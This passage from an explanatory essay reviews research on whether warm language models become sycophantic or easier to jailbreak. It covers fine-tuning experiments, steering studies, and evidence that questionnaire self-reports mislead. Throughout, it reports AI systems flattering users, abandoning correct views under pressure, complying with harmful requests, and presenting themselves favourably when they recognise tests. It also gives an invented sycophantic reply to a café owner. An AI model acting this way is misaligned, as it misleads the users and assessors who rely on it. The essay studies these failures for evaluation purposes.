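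The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may lose more knowledge during such training. The cold control included no model that small. Shi and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust any experiment that compares a warm model only with its untrained original, but they provide little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, Llama resisted the user's view on only 3.7% of their sycophancy questions, so warmth could hardly have made it more agreeable.

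They also tried matching the tone to the task in a smaller set of 4,803 examples, where the replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and safety, firm when a user was seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. Llama's resistance rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, and the other two models improved less, so all three still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. This approach also teaches the model to be firm on some topics and warm on others, but the café owner who is about to put her savings into a bad plan needs both in the same reply.

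### Blunt users and calm replies

In June 2026, Cheung and Yang tried to train a model to be warm without yielding. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, they argue that a model learns from ordinary empathetic dialogue that being warm means going along with people, because the users in it rarely push back. If the users are blunt and sceptical and the replies stay warm and calm, the training examples show warmth without easy agreement.

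The "low agreeableness" in the title describes the users in the training data, not the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreeable assistants are safer. If anything, an assistant that stays patient with a rude user shows the forgiving side of agreeableness.

The researchers chose low agreeableness after a pilot in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on ten sets of dialogues, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. The low-agreeableness set produced the lowest attack success rate. They then used the same model and the same 300 harmful requests in the main experiments. They acknowledge that this is circular, because data chosen for doing well on a test will tend to do well when the test is repeated. They therefore rely mainly on three other models, but they tested those models on the same requests.

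In the first experiment, each model was trained on 1,431 dialogues from one of several collections. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three of these collections.

| Training dialogues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| General empathetic dialogue | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| Emotional-support sessions | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
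| Disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

Training on general empathetic dialogues made attacks more successful in three of the four models. Training on dialogues with disagreeable users made attacks less successful in all four, though only by two to four points in Qwen and SmolLM3. The sets of dialogues came from different sources and differ in much more than the users' personalities. The researchers don't report how warm the models were after this experiment.

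The scoring is also crude. A reply counts as a successful attack unless it contains one of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model trained on people's small talk might answer a harmful request with "That sounds intense!", which gives no harmful information but would count as a successful attack. Some of Qwen's jump from 40% to 75% could come from such replies. Conversely, a reply that began "I'm sorry you're having such a hard week" and then gave full instructions would count as safe.

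### Rewriting one side or both

The second experiment is a better test, because all the dialogues came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o rewrote them in three ways:

- **Generic warmth:** it made the replies warmer, following the instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, and left the users' messages alone.
- **Blunt users:** it made the users' messages sceptical and direct, and left the replies alone.
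- **Blunt users and calm replies:** it rewrote the users' messages in the same way and made the replies warm and calming.

| Model | Before training | Generic warmth | Blunt users | Blunt users and calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

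In all four models, attacks succeeded less often after training on calm replies to blunt users than after training on generic warmth, although only Llama's difference remains significant after correction for the four comparisons. Compared with no training, attack success after the calm-reply training was much lower in Llama and Mistral but slightly higher in SmolLM3 and Qwen.

The paper is wrong to say that this version improved all four models on both this test and a second one with 265 prompts, whether it means compared with the untrained models or with generic warmth. SmolLM3 and Qwen did better untrained on the first test, and Qwen did better with generic warmth on the second (32.1% attack success, against 37.7%). The paper also seems to attribute its breakdown by type of harm to the wrong experiment. It assigns the breakdown to this one, but the figures for Llama average 51.3%, not 27.7%,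 and match the first experiment.

Training on data with blunt users and calm replies raised warmth in all four models. With blunt users alone, warmth fell in two models and rose only a little in the other two. Adding the calm replies raised attack success by 5 to 24 percentage points in every model except Mistral. So warmth still seems to have made models easier to attack, even with difficult users in the data. SmolLM3 doesn't fit this explanation, because adding calm replies raised its attack success from 18.0% to 42.3% without making it warmer.

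The warmth figures are uncertain. They come from a formula based on whether an old language model, GPT-2, assigns a higher probability to a reply after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that the formula matched people's judgements about which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same formula but also had people confirm that their models sounded warmer.

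Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the improvement to the disagreeable users. The instructions for calm replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement, while the instructions for generic warmth did neither. The calm replies may have been safer simply because GPT-4o followed those instructions. The experiment also has no version that pairs the original messages with the original replies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement with blunt users would have come from training on any of these conversations. Even training on generically warm replies reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama by 39 points.

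A third experiment used 1,000 mental-health conversations per version. In all four models, attack success was again lower after training on calm replies to blunt users than after training on generic warmth. The difference was largest in Llama (34% against 61%). But in Qwen, training on calm replies to blunt users still raised attack success from 51% to 66%.

Some of the safer replies were also evasive. When a user asked for help with serious violence, the model apologised, said it wasn't sure what the user meant and offered to help if they explained further. That counts as a refusal, but it invites the user to try again. In a longer conversation in the paper, the model repeated much the same introduction to the topic in every reply, even when the questions were harmless, and avoided the harmful request at the end that way.

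The approach is still worth pursuing. Like Latent Personality Alignment, which trains models to reject descriptions of bad character, it doesn't need a collection of harmful prompts. But the evidence supports only the claim that these small models gave in less often when their warm training data included difficult users and careful replies.

### The angle between warmth and compliance

Cheung and Yang also looked for an explanation inside the models. If warmth and compliance correspond to similar directions in a model's activations, pushing the model towards warmth will also push it towards compliance. Training that separates these two directions might then make a model warmer without making it more compliant.

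They found the warmth direction by subtracting the average activations for 100 neutral exchanges from those for 100 supportive ones. They found the compliance direction by subtracting the average for 54 harmful requests that Llama refused from the average for 100 that it answered. They then averaged the absolute cosine similarity of the two directions over selected layers. The table gives the cosines, with approximate angles in brackets.

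| Model | Before training | Generic warmth | Blunt users and calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 (32°) | 0.029 (88°) | 0.026 (89°) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 (86°) | 0.037 (88°) | 0.051 (87°) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 (88°) | 0.021 (89°) | 0.020 (89°) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 (87°) | 0.021 (89°) | 0.017 (89°) |

These angles don't explain the results. Generic warmth training left the directions almost at right angles in every model, yet it raised attack success in Qwen and SmolLM3. In those two models the directions were already nearly at right angles before training, so training had little overlap to remove. The two kinds of training also produced very similar angles, which differed by less than a fifth of a degree in Llama.

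Only Llama began with closely aligned directions. The compliance direction came from Llama's own answers and refusals, and the other models might have answered different requests than Llama did. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) adds another reason for caution: a tendency to give way may not correspond to any single direction that researchers can use.

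### Removing sycophancy can remove warmth

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of an older model, Llama 2 7B, and then measured both traits. Higher scores mean more of the trait.

| Change to the model | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
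| Both changes | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with the directions separated | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the model's warmth. Adding warmth didn't increase sycophancy, but this is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because the model was already very sycophantic and its warmth rose only slightly. Giving each trait its own axis, so that changing one would interfere less with the other, recovered about a third of the lost warmth, which suggests that the two traits were partly separable, at least in this model.

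Something similar may happen in larger models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect how sycophantic it is. According to a summary in *The Geometry of Yes*, sycophancy was associated with the representations for "loving", "happy" and "calm", and suppressing such positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Rehani and colleagues found that readers consistently saw more sycophancy in chatbots that seemed more empathetic.

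A developer who only suppresses sycophancy may therefore end up with a cold assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement instead, such as replies from skilled therapists. The source of the examples may matter as much as their content. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from the model that supplied its training data, even when the data look neutral. This is a possible concern for both of the main warmth experiments, because GPT-4o wrote their warm replies.

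### What current models can do

The clearest sign that warmth and yielding can be separated comes from newer models, though it involves instructions instead of training. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and often pushed back. An AI judge scored two failures separately, sycophancy and coldness. Sycophancy included dropping a well-supported view under pressure or giving undeserved praise. Coldness included ignoring or misrepresenting what users had said about their feelings, or overriding their choices.

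With ordinary instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, but seven of them were cold in no more than 5.5%. The exception, Grok 4.6, had the lowest rate of sycophancy and the highest rate of coldness (26.4%). Nearly all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of it.

Telling the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made all eight colder. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The researchers then gave four of the models instructions to be both firm and warm. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%. The other two models' rates fell by about half, and none of the four became colder.

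The researchers adjusted these instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The accuracy-first instructions still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy. But the results show that current models can be much less sycophantic without becoming colder. A model can therefore score high on the kind facets without being sycophantic, so a high overall score alone doesn't show whether a model is sycophantic. Whether training can make this behaviour the default remains largely untested in models of this size.

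### Two warm replies

Suppose the café owner tells an assistant that she lost her job in the spring, her family thinks her plan is foolish and she needs somebody to believe in it. In her forecast, 2,000 people walk past each day and each spends £4, for daily sales of £8,000. Rent and wages would cost £300 a day. Both of these invented replies are warm, but only one would help her avoid losing her savings.

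| Part of the reply | Warm and yielding | Warm and firm |
|---|---|---|
| Her feelings | "I'm so sorry about your job. You deserve people who believe in you!" | "I'm sorry about your job. It's hard when your family doubts something you care about this much." |
| The forecast | "With 2,000 people passing every day, £8,000 sounds very achievable." | "The forecast counts everyone who walks past as a customer. If one in 50 came in, you'd take £160 a day, which wouldn't cover your rent and wages." |
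| Her savings | "Trust your instincts and go for it. You've got this!" | "I wouldn't put your savings in on these figures. You'd need 75 customers a day before paying for ingredients. Could you count how many people go into a similar café nearby?" |

If she replied that she only wanted support, the firm assistant could say that it understood and offer to help her test the plan, but it should still not call the forecast sound. If she reported counting 90 customers a day at a similar café, it should change its view, because 90 customers would bring in £360. The next step would be to work out the cost of the ingredients.

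## What a questionnaire score shows about a model's conduct

Both invented assistants that answered the café owner could truthfully say that they sympathise with others and don't insult people, though only one gave her sound advice. A model's answers also might not describe its conduct at all. A self-report is a reply to a prompt, shaped by the same training as the model's other replies.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate themselves on 464 scales between opposites such as cruel and kind. The models mostly leaned towards kind. The researchers argue that sycophancy corrupts this trait in use, because a model optimised to appear kind will validate users instead of challenging them. But their evidence of bad conduct comes from news reports and court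 claims, such as a family's allegation that ChatGPT validated their 16-year-old son's thoughts of self-harm. They didn't test how the 22 models behave, so the models that rated themselves kindest could still be the ones that challenge users most.

### Favourable self-presentation

People tend to make themselves look good on questionnaires, a habit psychologists call social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tests models for this bias by varying how many of a questionnaire's 100 statements a model sees in one conversation. The number shouldn't matter if the answers reflect a settled trait.

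GPT-4's average agreeableness score rose from 3.64 when it was given one statement at a time to 4.41 when it was given 20. That rise of 0.77 points is 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, and about as large as the 0.79 rise that Fitz and colleagues got by telling GPT-4.1 to be extremely agreeable. GPT-4's openness, conscientiousness and extraversion scores also rose, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

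The models seem to have recognised the questionnaire. When Salecha and colleagues showed them five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five statements together. Scores shifted in the desirable direction for all eight models the researchers compared, and shifted more for the larger and newer ones. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

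In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggested that models pick up the habit from human writing and from reinforcement learning on human feedback. OpenAI linked the latter kind of training to GPT-4o's flattery.

The higher score may be the accurate one. When GPT-4 saw one statement at a time, all five of its trait scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64, so its answers may have been noncommittal. An assistant that helps people all day can accurately describe itself as helpful. But if the format alone can change a score by 0.77, small differences between models mean little. The three GPT models that Sakai and colleagues tested differed by only 0.03 in average agreeableness, which is too little to rank them when the standard deviations across 20 repeats were 0.13 to 0.32. All three scored well above the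 human average of 3.66.

### Agreeing with every item

How much yes-saying distorts a score depends on the balance of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If the habit raises every raw answer by *a* points, then:

Change in score = *a* × (forward-keyed items − reverse-keyed items) / all items

The table applies this to three invented ten-item scales and two real ones.

| Scale | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed | Score if every answer is 5 | Change if every answer rises by 1 |
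|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 3.00 | 0 |
| All forward-keyed | 10 | 0 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
| All reverse-keyed | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Big Five Inventory, agreeableness | 5 | 4 | 3.22 | +0.11 |
| Johnson's agreeableness items | 7 | 17 | 2.17 | −0.42 |

On the balanced scale, a model that answers 5 to everything gets the same score as one that really is middling, but averaging the positively keyed and reverse-keyed items separately would tell them apart. The gap Contreras found on extraversion (3.89 against 3.26) also allows a rough correction. If the habit of agreeing raised the first figure by *a* and lowered the second by *a*, then *a* is half the difference, or about 0.32, and the score without it is about 3.58.

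A tendency to agree with every item can't explain all of the shift in GPT-4's scores. Salecha and colleagues also tried a version of the questionnaire with every item reverse-keyed, so that agreeing with everything would lower the agreeableness score. GPT-4's scores still moved towards the desirable end as it was given more items, but by a little under 0.4 points on average instead of about 0.8.

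A sycophantic model could therefore score high on agreeableness by pleasing the tester. If most of the statements on a scale were flattering, it would only have to agree with them. On Johnson's items, where agreeing with everything lowers the score, it would have to recognise which answers make an assistant look good and deny the faults. In both cases the assessor would count sycophancy in the model's favour. None of these studies checked whether the models that present themselves most favourably also give in most to users. Researchers could easily check this by giving each model the items singly and then in batches of 20, and testing whether the models whose scores rise most also abandon correct answers most often.

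### Self-reports compared with behaviour

How stable a model's self-report looks depends on what the researcher varies. Fedorinina and colleagues found that newer models' Big Five answers hardly changed when they repeated the same prompt. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that answers varied widely between repeated measurements and that changing the input had large effects.

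Even when a model's self-ratings stay steady, the personality they describe can become less evident in what it writes. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' ratings of the characters they were playing with an observer's ratings. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, self-ratings of the high-intensity characters rose by 0.2 points, while the observer's ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

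Han and colleagues directly tested whether agreeableness is related to sycophancy. Each of 12 models answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a message from a user who favoured the opposite answer. The sycophancy score was the share of answers that changed. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so a change could be a reasonable second thought. Han and colleagues also describe no control in which the model sees the dilemma twice without the user's opinion, which would show how often its answer changes anyway.

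Across all 12 models, agreeableness had no clear relationship with sycophancy. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the six large models (a coefficient of 6.61) and less in the six small ones (−10.46). Both results were statistically significant. The large models are more like the assistants people use, and their result fits the argument that agreeableness is a warning sign, but it is one of 150 coefficients, covering six traits, five measures of behaviour and five groupings of models. About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction seen in people, about what chance would give.

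The same experiment's finding that agreeable personas were no more sycophantic also needs qualifying. The researchers tested three wordings of the persona. All three sharply raised self-reported agreeableness, and at least one also showed a significant link with sycophancy.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the previous one, suspected that the Big Five traits were too broad to predict specific behaviour. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. So they also asked models about their intentions in the task itself, such as whether they meant to rely on their own judgement or to defer when uncertain. Answers to such questions correlate with human behaviour at about 0.47.

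Stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47, as in people, when the questions came just before the dilemmas in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when the dilemmas came in a fresh conversation. Agreeableness did not predict sycophancy in either case.

The models' stated intentions stayed fairly consistent from one conversation to the next, but their behaviour didn't. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in when questions about independent judgement were still in the conversation. Without those questions, they changed at least three quarters of their answers. The questionnaire had worked as an instruction, so an assessor who asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same chat would get a reassuring result but learn little about the model's ordinary conduct.

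These correlations describe how each model varied across 54 runs with different settings and wordings, and one model's agreeableness may not vary much under those conditions. They don't show whether self-reports can rank different models. Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports can help with choosing between models, because differences in self-report tracked differences in average behaviour. That evidence is weak because it comes from only 11 models.

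Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared more models and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They took 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them as advice, for example that people who are upset with someone should put themselves in that person's shoes. They used these to build 2,262 situations in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Twenty-five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated the statements and advised the users.

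The statements and the situations concerned the same conduct, so the models' self-ratings should have easily predicted their advice. The researchers compared the two only where people disagreed about what to do, to avoid cases with an obvious answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models with higher self-ratings on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice than models with lower ones. Random advice can't explain the mismatch. The models had firm tendencies that their self-ratings did not reflect, and in situations where people split evenly, the average model gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time.

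None of the four traits is agreeableness, though empathy is close to tender-mindedness and low assertiveness is close to compliance. The experiment also measures the advice a model gives, and a model that gives timid advice could still stand up to its own user. In one situation, a colleague was spreading lies about the user's work. About 80% of people favoured confronting the colleague at once, while Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go to keep the peace.

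### The case for trusting the score

The best-known defence of personality tests for models is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). It tested 18 models with two personality questionnaires of different lengths and 11 other psychological tests, to check the scores' reliability and construct validity. Scores are reliable if answers to items on the same trait agree with one another. They have construct validity if they rise and fall with other measures of the same trait, and less with measures of different traits. Reliability and validity were both stronger in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The scores also matched the personality expressed in text the models wrote.

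Other work supports the idea that self-descriptions become more coherent as models improve. Prama and colleagues compared each model's ratings of itself with the way traits go together in people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The correlation was 0.87 for GPT-5.0 but only 0.08 for Llama 4, whose ratings described it as both kind and traitorous. In Han and colleagues' experiment, only the largest Qwen model had links between traits and behaviour that matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

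These results show that the answers aren't noise, but they don't show that the answers describe conduct. A model that presents itself favourably will do so on every item and every test, so its answers will be consistent. Salecha and colleagues found high reliability in models whose scores depended on the number of questions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, when models had personas, the agreeableness items had the same reliability as in people (0.79 on the usual index), but agreeableness didn't predict sycophancy.

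Kocielnik and colleagues also object to using written text to check questionnaire scores. Studies of that kind put the same persona description in the questionnaire prompt and the writing prompt. A model told that it is kind will describe itself as kind in the questionnaire and write kindly, which is good evidence that it can keep up a character in words. But the default assistant has no such description, and a kind writing style doesn't determine whether a model will give up a correct answer. Written text is therefore a largely adequate check for someone designing a character's voice, but it leaves out the behaviour that matters to someone assessing safety.

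### A test that would separate kindness from yielding

A better experiment than these would use cases with right answers, unlike the moral dilemmas, and would keep the questionnaire out of the conversation. The user should send several messages, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that nearly all sycophancy appeared after the first reply. Most importantly, the test should include cases in which agreeing or helping is right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone and refused everything would get a perfect score.

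Such a test crosses two conditions: what the right response is, and whether the user applies pressure.

| Right response | Example |
|---|---|
| Agree | The café owner now counts one passer-by in 50 as a customer and asks if that is more realistic. |
| Disagree | She counts every passer-by and asks if the forecast is sound. |
| Help | The landlord asks how to give his tenant proper notice of a visit. |
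| Refuse | He asks how to open the tenant's door without a key. |

Each example has two versions of equal length. In one, the user follows up with neutral questions. In the other, the user pleads, complains or insists without offering new evidence. This restriction matters because a model should change its mind if the café owner reports a proper count of customers.

When the right response is to disagree or refuse, the share of conversations without pressure in which the model does so measures protection, because the reply protects the café owner's savings or the tenant's home. The increase in how often the model agrees or helps once the user applies pressure measures yielding. Protection is only a rough guide to kindness, since a model could also miss the flaw in the forecast through ignorance. To check for that, the researcher could first ask the model about the same figures without mentioning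 a user's hopes.

Raters should give tone its own score. They may mistake agreement for warmth, so they should compare the tone of replies that reach the same verdict, such as two refusals.

Here are invented results for two models with the same self-report score:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported agreeableness (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Warmth of tone (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
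| **Yes answers (%)** | | |
| Agreeing is right, no pressure | 95 | 95 |
| Agreeing is right, pressure | 96 | 98 |
| Disagreeing is right, no pressure | 8 | 10 |
| Disagreeing is right, pressure | 12 | 65 |
| Helping is right, no pressure | 94 | 93 |
| Helping is right, pressure | 95 | 97 |
| Refusing is right, no pressure | 5 | 6 |
| Refusing is right, pressure | 7 | 38 |

The two models are equally warm, and without pressure Model A responds correctly 94% of the time and Model B 93%, so a test with polite users would rate them about equal. Under pressure, Model B's rate of agreeing with false claims rises by 55 points and its rate of helping with harmful requests by 32, while Model A's rates rise by 4 and 2.

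A hundred conversations per cell would be enough to detect differences as large as Model B's. To reliably detect a smaller difference, such as a rise from 10% to 15%, a researcher would need nearly 700 conversations with pressure and as many without.

Running the test on many models would also show whether the questionnaire is any use as a shortcut. If it is, the kind facets should predict protection, and the yielding facets should predict the rise in yielding under pressure. With 25 models, as many as Taubenfeld and colleagues used, a correlation would have to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If compliance scores were unrelated to yielding, agreeable assistants might still give way, but their questionnaire scores would be no evidence that they do.

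### What an assessor may infer

A total score shows how a model describes itself in a particular format. A very low score is a reason to test for hostility. A score of 4.3 doesn't show whether the model is sycophantic or complies with harmful requests. A gap of a few tenths between two models is smaller than the change Salecha and colleagues produced in GPT-4 by showing it more items at once. An assessor who reports a total should also say how many items the model saw at a time and give separate averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

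A facet profile can suggest which behaviour to test first. If a model scores high on trust and compliance but low on straightforwardness, cases with an insistent user are the obvious place to start. The profile is still self-description, though, so the model's answers about straightforwardness need checking as much as its answers about kindness. Compliance scores may be an especially poor guide to choices. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a test built from concrete situations agreed only weakly with the NEO questionnaire on that facet. The situational test was also worse than the questionnaire at predicting outside criteria, so presenting a question as a story doesn't make it a good measure of behaviour.

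A behavioural test gives the strongest evidence of how often a particular version of the model, with particular standing instructions, gives way in situations like those tested. It can't show whether a refusal comes from concern for the tenant or from a rule about locks. A model might also identify the test, as several identified a questionnaire from five statements, so the cases should look like ordinary conversations. The test should be repeated after any update to the model or its instructions, since an update can change the assistant's conduct within days, as the GPT-4o update did in April 2025.
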